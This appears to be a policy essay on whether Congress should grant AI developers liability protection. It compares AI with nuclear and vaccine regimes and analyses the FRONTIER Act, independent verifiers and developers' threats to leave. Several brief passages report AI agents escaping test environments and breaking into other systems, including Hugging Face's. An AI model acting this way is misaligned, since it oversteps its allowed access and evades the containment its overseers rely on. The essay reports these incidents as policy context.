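Cybersecurity is the most likely exception. According to CSIS, Anthropic's Mythos model has found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used operating systems and browsers, and Anthropic restricted it to vetted users in April 2026. CSIS also cites a Gallagher Re estimate that attackers now exploit a newly disclosed flaw within about 10 hours, down from more than two years in 2018. Defenders therefore need to find and repair flaws before anyone else publishes them.

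Suppose one developer has a model that can find serious flaws in power grid software, and its nearest rival will need three months to match it. The government could wait that long for most purposes, but not if a hostile state had a similar model and could attack in the meantime. The government would then need the company's model immediately, and the company would be in much the same position as the swine flu vaccine manufacturers in 1976, who held back the vaccine until Congress protected them from liability. A stronger model for battlefield planning or intelligence could create the same dependence.

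Defense officials evidently take this danger seriously. The June memorandum requires prior approval before anyone disables, degrades or modifies an AI system that American forces depend on. The government deals with its dependence by restricting the supplier and offers no liability protection in return. The Defense Production Act of 1950 also lets the president require companies to put defense orders ahead of other work, and it protects them from damages for what they do to comply. How far the president's power extends to AI models is uncertain.

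A three-month lead could justify an emergency contract with the developer. It would be a weak basis for a permanent law covering the whole industry, because a different company might be ahead by the time the law took effect.

### Indemnity for government contractors

The government can already protect a developer on a particular defense contract. Under Public Law 85-804, which Congress passed in 1958, the president can authorize agencies to add unusual terms to contracts when this would help national defense, including indemnities against risks that are "unusually hazardous or nuclear". The contract has to define the risk, and a senior official has to approve the indemnity. The government then pays losses from that risk that the company's insurance does not cover, unless the company's principal officials acted in bad faith or committed willful misconduct. In 1998 the Army used this power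 to protect the manufacturer of its anthrax vaccine.

Suppose a developer with $300 million of insurance supplies a model to defend military power systems. An error by the model blacks out a region, and outsiders win $3 billion in damages. If the contract indemnifies the developer against that risk, the insurers pay $300 million and the government pays the remaining $2.7 billion. Victims receive the full amount, which a liability cap would not guarantee. If the same company's chatbot gives a customer dangerous medical advice, the indemnity does not apply, and the company is liable as usual.

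The Supreme Court also gave military contractors a defense against design-defect claims in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A contractor is not liable if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The defense might cover a model built to order for the military, but a developer that sells the military an ordinary commercial model would struggle to show that the government had approved a precise design.

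An indemnity is harder to draw up for AI than for a vaccine batch or a missile, because the same model may serve the military and thousands of businesses, and one fault could cause losses to both. Military work still adds a separate risk, which the government can cover without changing what the developer owes to everyone else. The developer might say that protection for the military losses alone is not enough, but it already sells to those businesses without protection because they provide most of its revenue.

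### How China uses insurance to promote AI

On March 2, 2026, four Chinese government bodies issued 20 measures to expand "sci-tech insurance", which covers the risks of developing and using new technology. CSIS reports that the measures make AI a priority for specialized insurance and dedicated risk reserves, with the first pilots in the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta. The state-controlled insurer PICC had already begun selling insurance against claims that AI-generated content infringes copyright, misuses a person's likeness or damages a reputation.

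CSIS contrasts this with the United States, where the federal government has no position on whether AI insurance should expand and state officials are approving exclusions. The contrast is real, but CSIS goes too far when it writes that Chinese firms face no shortage of cover like the one threatening small American businesses, because China is still building the reserve system it announced. According to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to boost high-quality development of sci-tech insurance* (2026), sci-tech insurance provided about 8 trillion yuan ($1.16 trillion) of cover in 2025, and premiums rose 44 percent. Those figures cover technology in general, so they do not show how much AI risk Chinese insurers have accepted. AI also shares its priority status with quantum technology, hydrogen energy, nuclear fusion and several other fields.

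A government can help companies insure a technology it favors without limiting what injured people may claim, as China does. In 1957 and 1986, Congress combined such help with limits on claims. A reserve that pays part of an insurer's losses makes cover cheaper without changing victims' right to sue. The United States could not simply copy China's method, because China controls its major insurers and Chinese companies face fewer lawsuits. But Congress could subsidize cover for businesses that adopt AI, or for small developers, without changing the largest developers' liability.

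## Is there a regulator strong enough to hold AI developers to a deal?

Helping companies buy insurance doesn't change their legal duties, but capping their liability weakens one of their reasons to be careful, so something else has to give them a reason to take care.

### Why a liability shield needs a regulator

A liability cap, like the limit that bankruptcy sets, can make a worthwhile safety measure a bad investment for the developer. Suppose a measure costs $30 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point, which prevents $100 million of expected harm a year. If Congress capped the developer's liability at $1 billion, the measure would reduce its expected liability by only $10 million a year, and the company would be $20 million a year better off without it.

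A regulator can restore the incentive by requiring the measure and fining developers that skip it. It needs staff who can tell whether the measure works and inspectors who can find out whether the developer uses it. The fine must also allow for violations that inspectors miss. If they catch one in four, the fine has to exceed $80 million, because a quarter of that is the $20 million the developer saves by skipping the measure. A regulator that can cancel a licence doesn't need to calculate so carefully, since a company without a licence loses all its sales.

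### What the nuclear and vaccine regulators could do

The Atomic Energy Commission controlled reactors from the design stage onwards. A company needed a permit to build a plant and a licence to run it. The Commission set the technical standards, sent inspectors to the site, and could suspend or revoke the licence. It also owned the national laboratories, which employed many of the country's reactor experts. Congress did not let it impose civil fines until 1969, but the threat of losing a licence was a stronger deterrent than a fine.

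The Atomic Energy Commission was a weaker regulator because it also had the job of promoting nuclear power. In 1956 its safety advisers reported that they didn't have enough information to say that Fermi 1, an experimental reactor planned for a site between Detroit and Toledo, would be safe there. The Commission issued the construction permit anyway and kept the report from the public. This helps explain why Congress insisted on public safety reports in 1957. Some of Fermi 1's fuel melted in 1966, without a serious release of radiation. In 1974 Congress abolished the Commission and gave its licensing work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

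Vaccine makers needed a federal licence for each product and another for the factory. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which took over vaccine regulation in 1972, could inspect the factory, demand samples and test results from a batch, and forbid its sale until satisfied. Controls were weaker in April 1955, when federal officials licensed the first polio vaccine within hours of hearing that it worked and relied mainly on the manufacturers' own tests of each batch. Some batches from Cutter Laboratories contained live virus, which paralyzed about 200 people and killed ten. The government had Cutter recall its vaccine, briefly suspended the whole program and tightened the tests. When Congress made the vaccine liability bargain in 1986, it was relying on a system that had been operating for three decades since that failure.

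### What governments can require of AI developers now

A developer can release a frontier model without approval from any American agency. The nearest substitute is the executive order of June 2, 2026, which gave several agencies until August 1 to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). A model that exceeds a secret threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". The government then asks for up to 30 days of access before the developer releases the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Developers take part voluntarily. The order also provides for binding directives on cyber defense, as Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) describes, but such directives bind federal agencies, not AI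 companies.

The director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can catch a mistake, and that the order has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. The paper proposes that federally funded research centers, such as one run by the nonprofit MITRE, assess the models, because these centers don't depend on developers for money.

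The government has shown that it can stop a model without a licensing law. On June 12, ten days after that order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice, although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

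The withdrawal is the best evidence that the United States already has a strong AI regulator, and the power to stop a product can frighten a company into caution. But a liability bargain also needs duties that the company can know in advance and that outsiders can check. Export controls, which exist to keep technology out of foreign hands, give developers no published safety standard to meet, and Congress has exempted most decisions under them from ordinary court review.

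The government has some of the expertise it would need. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, develops tests for advanced models and tracks how American and foreign systems compare. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, notes that the center has no legal authority to regulate. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill (House Science Committee, 2026) would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. A later administration would find it harder to close a center that has its own statute, but the center would still need separate powers over developers.

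Outside inspection of the largest developers depends mainly on the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. The six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have until December 31 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check.

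State laws are binding but narrower. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks from January 2027 and incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of these laws requires a state to approve a model. They cap penalties at $1 million to $3 million, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. Those caps are far below the $80 million needed in the example above, and Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

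The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $50 billion of turnover could owe $1.5 billion. Bloomberg reported in December that the Commission planned to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think an exemption for research puts such tests outside the law. European officials also have no duty to enforce safety promises that companies make to Congress.

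The United States does not meet the test set for this condition. It has people who can judge the evidence and it has stopped two models, but no agency can set binding safety standards for frontier models or demand the information needed to check them.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with four cosponsors from both parties. One cosponsor, Erin Houchin, cited an AI system's escape from its developer's test environment that week, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill is H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

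It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the detailed rules and license independent verification organizations (IVOs), the private bodies that check developers' safety measures. That goes further than the White House wanted a few months earlier, when its policy framework told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", as Zweifel-Keegan points out. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the one before:

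| Tier | Which developers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Have begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it |
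| Very large | Over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire an IVO to judge whether the safety measures are good enough |

The audit and the IVO's assessment have different purposes. If a developer promises to test whether each of its models could help with biological weapons, an auditor checks that it ran the tests, while an IVO has to judge whether those tests would reveal a dangerous model.

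King, who supports the bill, sees two loopholes. A laboratory could spend far more than $10 billion on research and still escape the top tier because it had no revenue. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so if better methods let a developer train an equally dangerous model with fewer operations, that model could fall outside the law altogether.

### How an IVO would work

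An applicant for an IVO licence would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff and how it would keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary could license the applicant only after finding it independent of the AI industry and every part of its plan adequate. A very large developer would then choose an IVO, pay it and give it access to internal records, staff and systems. The assessment would cover models the developer uses only internally as well as those it sells.

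At least every six months, the IVO would send its findings to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any weaknesses, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether the plan was good enough. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

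The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that failed could stay on sale, because the bill does not make failure itself a violation. The developer would have to respond to the IVO's criticism, and the Under Secretary could order another assessment. The Under Secretary's rules might also require corrections in some cases. But the bill does not expressly require a developer to hold back a model until the IVO is satisfied, whereas the FDA could hold back a batch of vaccine.

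The system would also take time to start. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, the rules would be due by June 30. Even if the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO that day, existing developers would have until mid-2028 to hire one. The bill authorizes no budget for the Under Secretary's office beyond fees to cover registration costs. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have given CAISI $100 million a year.

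### Emergency orders and penalties

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including one still in development. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent to wait. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold one and decide.

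A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. Courts could not review a provisional order on its own, except on constitutional grounds. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and, by default, later models trained largely on that model's outputs.

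A company seeking a licence has to show that its product is safe before selling it, whereas a government issuing an emergency order has to show that the danger is imminent, possibly after millions of people have begun using the model. Open-weight models are the hardest case, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies even if ordered to.

The bill would also bar any federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through these orders, and developers could sue to stop any other attempt. This would rule out another withdrawal through export controls if catastrophic risk were a substantial part of the reason. The clause might not apply if officials acted only to keep the technology from a foreign rival.

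Most violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $10 million a day. Willfully defying an order could also bring up to ten years in prison. In the earlier example, a fine of $1 million a day would reach $80 million after 80 days. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the maximum fine would be about half of one percent of its revenue for most violations and about 5 percent for defying an emergency order. A court order to stop would matter more than either fine.

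| Power | Reactor and vaccine regulators | US oversight of AI now | With the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Compulsory licences | None; voluntary early access | None; registration and a report |
| Inspection | Government inspectors | Voluntary tests and audits; state audits from 2028 | Compulsory access for private verifiers |
| Technical staff | Large laboratories and in-house scientists | CAISI and the National Security Agency | A new Under Secretary's office and IVOs |
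| Stopping a product | Suspend a licence or hold back a batch | Export controls | Emergency orders |
| Main penalty | Loss of the licence | State fines of up to $3 million | Daily fines; prison for defying an order |

### Preemption and progress in Congress

In exchange for federal oversight, states could no longer impose new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. It is somewhat unclear whether the bill would override California's law, SB 53, because the bill bars "new substantive obligations" and SB 53 is already in force. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and enforce laws that don't single out AI developers.

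The ban on state rules would take effect on enactment, while developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and arrange their first audits. If courts read the ban broadly, Californians could lose a working law a year before its replacement took effect. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that the bill drops the earlier draft's protections for whistleblowers. An employee could report a dangerous model to the Under Secretary, but the bill would not protect them from being fired for it.

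The preemption is nevertheless much narrower than in the earlier draft, which more than 200 state legislators from 42 states opposed. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called that draft "net-negative as written" but described the FRONTIER Act as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to King.

Some senators wanted a stronger regulator. In September, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block an unsafe release, subject to a challenge in court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). They also considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). A coalition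 organized by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the Senate to have the government set the standards, require independent audits and let states go further.

The Senate talks had stalled by September 29 (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The House was moving slowly too. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, had pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Eleven other AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

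### Who gets a liability shield?

The FRONTIER Act contains no liability shield for developers, so a developer with a perfect assessment could still face an ordinary negligence suit. Some state bills would give legal protection to developers that pass a verifier's checks.

The text does protect the IVOs, though the summary leaves this out. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO for losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless the IVO's willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The victim would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that followed its legal duties and the Under Secretary's rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct. A business that lost only property could not sue the IVO even if the IVO had lied.

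Most firms might refuse the work without some protection. Suppose an IVO with $50 million of assets carelessly approves a model that then causes $10 billion of damage. Victims could recover at most half a cent on the dollar from the IVO, so the immunity costs them little. But it also removes a good reason for the IVO to be careful, which is the prospect of losing $50 million. Congress could instead have capped an IVO's liability at the amount of insurance the IVO could buy, as it did for reactors.

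The bill's scope also limits the kind of bargain it could support. It covers only catastrophic risks, so a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, would normally fall outside it. If Congress used the bill's system to justify a shield against all lawsuits, nobody would make developers take care to prevent those ordinary injuries.

### Can private verifiers replace an agency?

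The idea behind IVOs comes from a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The government would set the goals, and licensed private regulators would compete to find how best to meet them. King argues that such firms could attract former AI engineers, insurance experts and staff from public safety institutes. The firms could also change their tests as models changed, whereas Congress would have to amend a law that specified today's tests.

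Independent verification organizations (IVOs) have advantages over a government agency in expertise and speed. Frontier developers pay salaries that an agency cannot match, and they release new models every few months. An IVO that already knew a company's systems could examine a new model much faster than officials who had to learn those systems first.

Competition is a weaker argument, because developers choose the IVO. King expects developers to avoid firms with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive, but they would have at least as much reason to avoid a strict one. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, because banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and could switch to a more generous agency.

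IVOs would also have very few customers. If three IVOs split six equally paying developers evenly, each would have two clients and would lose half its revenue if one left. The bill tries to limit the pressure to please clients through conflict-of-interest rules, yearly reports to Congress on the IVOs' independence, and the loss of a licence for poor work. For the simpler compliance audits, it expressly bars developers from making payment depend on the result. It has no explicit ban of this kind for IVOs, although the Under Secretary could add one.

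Inspectors can report more honestly when the companies they inspect don't choose or pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Congress could copy this by having developers pay into a fund and letting the Under Secretary assign the IVOs. Findings about AI safety are harder to recheck than readings of chimney smoke, but a developer could no longer replace an IVO for being strict.

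Even an independent inspector needs someone to act on its warnings. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. It criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators there had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. It stayed closed for about two years, until its owner convinced the Commission that the staff would run it properly. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could keep an AI model off the market that long only by issuing about eight consecutive 90-day orders, each with its own finding that catastrophe was imminent.

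## Can frontier AI developers credibly threaten to leave?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, but a company can also choose to leave a business. Congress protected reactor suppliers and vaccine makers from liability partly because it believed they would otherwise leave the market.

### Two tests for an exit threat

An exit threat is credible if the firm would be better off leaving than staying without protection. Let P be the profit the firm would give up by leaving, before any liability. Let L be the liability it expects to pay if it stays, and A what it could earn by putting the same people and equipment to other uses. The threat is credible if:

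A > P − L

Even a credible threat may not move a government. It has force only if the state would lose more from the exit than from granting the shield. Let H be the public's loss from the exit, and S the cost of the shield to taxpayers and victims, including any extra accidents it causes. The threat has force if:

H > S

H is roughly the public's monthly loss without the product multiplied by the number of months until someone else supplies a substitute, and it depends mainly on the number of months.

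The whooping-cough vaccine shows how the tests work. In December 1984 Connaught, one of three American suppliers of the combined DTP vaccine, told a House subcommittee that it could ship 3 million doses within 60 days if the government indemnified it, Pink Sheet reported. At Lederle's price of $2.80 and production cost of 20 cents, those doses would have earned $7.8 million before overheads and liability. If one dose in 310,000 led to a lasting injury, as the British study had estimated, families would have blamed them for about 9.7 injuries. At $1 million each, Connaught would have owed $9.7 million. Suppose that the doses had no other use, so A is zero. In millions of dollars:

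0 > 7.8 − 9.7 = −1.9

Connaught would have done better not to ship the vaccine. But if only half the families had won, it would have owed about $4.8 million and still come out $3 million ahead by shipping, so a threat to withhold the doses would have been a bluff. An average also understates the danger to a company without insurance. Connaught's general manager, David Williams, told the subcommittee that one bad reaction could wipe the company out.

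To gauge the force of the threat, suppose a long shortage caused 5,000 extra cases of whooping cough, about twice the number reported in 1983, at an average cost of $10,000 per case. The public would lose $50 million, while an indemnity would cost the government $9.7 million, so the government should pay for the indemnity.

Now take an AI developer in 2026 that earns $20 billion a year above the costs it could avoid by closing. It expects to pay $1.5 billion a year in ordinary claims. It also faces a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster, but it has only $250 billion to lose, so that risk adds $2.5 billion a year to its expected liability. If it closed, it could earn $3 billion a year by renting out its computers. In billions of dollars:

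3 > 20 − 4 = 16

The inequality is false, so the threat to leave is not credible. If the developer could pay for the whole disaster, its expected liability would be $21.5 billion and closing would be the better choice. Bankruptcy therefore weakens the threat, because a company has less reason to close to avoid damages it could never pay. A disaster would also destroy the developer's future profits, but that is not a reason to close, because closing would give up those profits for certain.

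The threat has little force either. If customers would lose $5 billion a month until they switched to a rival, and switching took two months, the developer's exit would cost the public $10 billion. Shielding the developer from all $4 billion of its yearly liability for ten years, the original term of the Price-Anderson Act, would cost $40 billion. The exit would cost more than the shield only if customers needed over eight months to switch.

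A smaller request would be harder to refuse if the developer would otherwise leave, because a shield that cost the public $500 million a year would total $5 billion over the decade, less than the cost of switching. This developer would stay anyway, so the government has no reason to pay even that.

Developers could do more damage by leaving together, since customers would then have nobody to switch to. They are allowed to lobby together, but an agreement to withdraw until Congress acted might break antitrust law. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Washington lawyers who had jointly refused to take new cases for poor defendants until the city paid them more.

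### How real were the earlier threats?

General Electric was building the Dresden reactor in Illinois when Congress first considered nuclear liability. Francis McCune, a vice president of the company, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that he would have to recommend a halt if Congress adjourned without passing a suitable law. Charles Weaver of Westinghouse said his company could not go ahead with a test reactor in Pennsylvania without financial protection. Their testimony appears in a federal district court ruling, *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977), published in the Environmental Law Reporter. Both companies could afford to stop because they had plenty of other business. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission was also urging Congress to act.

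In 1975, when Congress was deciding whether to renew the Act, some of the firmest warnings came from suppliers with little at stake in nuclear power. Ingersoll-Rand said it would stop supplying key components unless its liability was limited. Fred R. Rippy, Inc., which made tiny reactor parts, said it would probably stop bidding, although it believed it was the only American supplier of them. A larger supplier proposed a contract with Duke Power that would end if the Act lapsed, with Duke owing the supplier its costs plus a reasonable profit. This clause is better evidence than testimony, because the supplier risked losing a customer by asking for it.

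The residents who challenged the liability cap in court needed these threats to be true, because to have the right to sue they had to show that the Price-Anderson Act had led to the two plants near their homes. Judge James McMillan agreed that without the Act, Duke would not have been building the plants and probably could not finish and run them. Duke vice president W. S. Lee was less sure. He testified that he would recommend going ahead without the Act, but that suppliers and investors might refuse to take part.

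The Supreme Court upheld the cap in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978) and accepted McMillan's findings about the threats as not "clearly erroneous", according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Judges as Statesmen* (1978). Under that standard, a higher court leaves a trial judge's findings of fact alone unless they are plainly wrong, so the justices did not decide for themselves whether the industry would have left. McMillan had relied heavily on what companies told Congress while asking for protection, when they had a reason to exaggerate.

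Vaccine makers went beyond warnings. On June 13, 1984, Wyeth announced that it would stop selling whooping-cough vaccine because of lawsuits and the cost of insurance, according to the National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985). The same month, Connaught said it would fill only existing contracts. Both companies kept their production lines open but were no longer willing to risk being sued. Wyeth sold its vaccine to Lederle, which distributed it under its own label, and Connaught had about 7 million doses at various stages of production by December.

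Their withdrawal still mattered because the country had no quick substitute. When some of Lederle's batches failed the company's own tests, CDC's *Diphtheria-Tetanus-Pertussis Vaccine Shortage* warned that some areas might run out from January 1985. The National Research Council estimated that an existing manufacturer would need six to eight months to increase production and that a new factory would take two to four years. The government had begun to stockpile several other childhood vaccines but had no stock of this one.

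Connaught nevertheless returned without a liability shield. According to CDC, it found insurance and resumed full distribution on April 25, 1985, about a year and a half before Congress passed the Vaccine Injury Act. The U.S. Supreme Court later counted Connaught as one of two manufacturers that lawsuits had driven out of the market and did not treat its absence as temporary. Families and public health programs paid high prices for the vaccine in the meantime. Lederle charged $11.40 a dose in 1986, according to Pink Sheet, and later cut its price to $5.41 plus tax as lawsuits declined.

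Vaccine makers also had reasons besides lawsuits to leave the business. According to the National Academies, more than half of American producers stopped production between 1968 and 1977, before the wave of DTP suits began. The manufacturers' threat to leave was therefore real but partly reversible, and Congress might have kept some suppliers by helping them find insurance.

### Closing down or moving abroad

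An AI developer can leave in several ways, and the ones that cost it least usually do the public least harm.

Ending model development would be the most drastic way to leave. A developer such as Anthropic would lose its main source of revenue but still have to pay for much of its computing, which is under contracts it cannot cancel. It would also remain liable for models it had already sold. Google could close its model business and rely on advertising, as Lederle's parent company could have survived without vaccines, but it would then have to buy AI for its search engine from a competitor.

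A developer that moved its headquarters to London would still face American injury claims unless it also gave up its American customers. American courts can generally hear a claim against a foreign company that sells its product in the United States and injures someone there. The developer would also need new data centers abroad or have to keep running American ones.

California legislators faced a version of this threat in 2024 over SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes from models that cost more than $100 million to train, and let the state's attorney general sue those that did not. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever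 it was headquartered, and that technology companies had given the same false warning about California's privacy law.

The industry was divided. Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Elon Musk, who owned the AI developer xAI, supported it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. But his main objection was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost rather than the risks of their use.

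The warnings may have influenced Newsom, but nobody can tell whether companies would have acted on them. A year later he signed SB 53, which has much lighter penalties, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their headquarters in California. They might have left under the stricter bill, though Wiener's point about moving would have applied to that bill too.

### Withholding products from one place

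In May 2023, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply but would "cease operations" in Europe if it could not. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, replied that the rules were not up for negotiation, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, likened Altman's remark to blackmail. Two days after his remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. In The Decoder's view (2023), the company had never intended to hand such a large market to Google.

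The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and the following year OpenAI signed the voluntary code that helps developers of general-purpose models comply with it. Meta refused to sign the code but stayed in Europe.

Companies have been readier to hold back single products. The delays in the table arose mostly from disputes over privacy and competition law, not over liability for injuries:

| Product | Available elsewhere | Available in the EU | Main issue |
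|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Throughout | Withdrawn March 2023, restored April 2023 | Privacy |
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition law |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | No detailed reason given |

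OpenAI gave way in Italy after the data-protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. It restored ChatGPT there after adding privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. Meta first released its assistant in Europe with fewer features than Americans had. European users waited between one month and a year and a half for these products and could use others in the meantime.

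Meta has held back some open-weight models for longer. Its licenses for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 and for Llama 4 exclude companies based in the EU. Meta gives these models away, so it loses hardly any revenue by withholding them.

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses and relax some privacy rules. Large European companies had also asked for a postponement, so the proposal should not be credited mainly to American companies withholding products.

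Illinois offers a closer parallel to liability, because its biometric privacy law lets people sue for at least $1,000 when a company mishandles data such as face scans. Sony does not sell its Aibo robot dog there because the dog recognizes faces, and in 2018 Google blocked Illinois users from a feature that matched their selfies with paintings. Legislators reduced the law's damages in 2024, after the state's supreme court had suggested they review the law in a case that White Castle, a restaurant chain, said could cost it $17 billion. The prospect of a ruinous judgment against a local employer had put much more pressure on legislators than the loss of these products.

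Withdrawing a product can succeed if the product earns the company little and users miss it. When Canada required large platforms to pay for news in 2023, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there, and Google threatened to remove news links from its search results. Google then agreed with the government to pay a fixed C$100 million a year, which limited its costs, while Meta kept its block. News was a small part of both companies' business, but frontier models are most of what OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

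The EU's new product liability rules will soon provide a more direct test. They apply to products sold after December 9, 2026, and treat software, including AI, as a product for which a manufacturer can be liable even if it was not careless.

### Delaying releases and keeping models internal

A developer can easily carry out a threat to delay a release, but its customers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would be worth $2 billion a month more to them than the previous one, a three-month delay costs them $6 billion, or less if a rival releases a similar model in the meantime.

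The developer could instead keep its best model for its own use, such as writing its software, speeding up its research or producing results to sell. This threat is more credible than a threat to close because the company would keep part of the model's value. Anthropic limited Mythos to vetted users because of the model's hacking abilities, which shows that a developer can hold back a valuable model and stay in business.

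Governments could lose a great deal if several developers did this, because officials would have less access to the best models and know less about how companies were using them. But governments could respond by demanding inspections, and the FRONTIER Act would already cover models that a developer uses only internally.

Keeping a model internal would not end a developer's liability. It removes the risk that a customer will misuse the model, but the model could still escape and harm people who had never used the company's products. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were still being tested. Pringle reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said OpenAI's management was responsible for the incident.

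### Could others leave if the large developers stayed?

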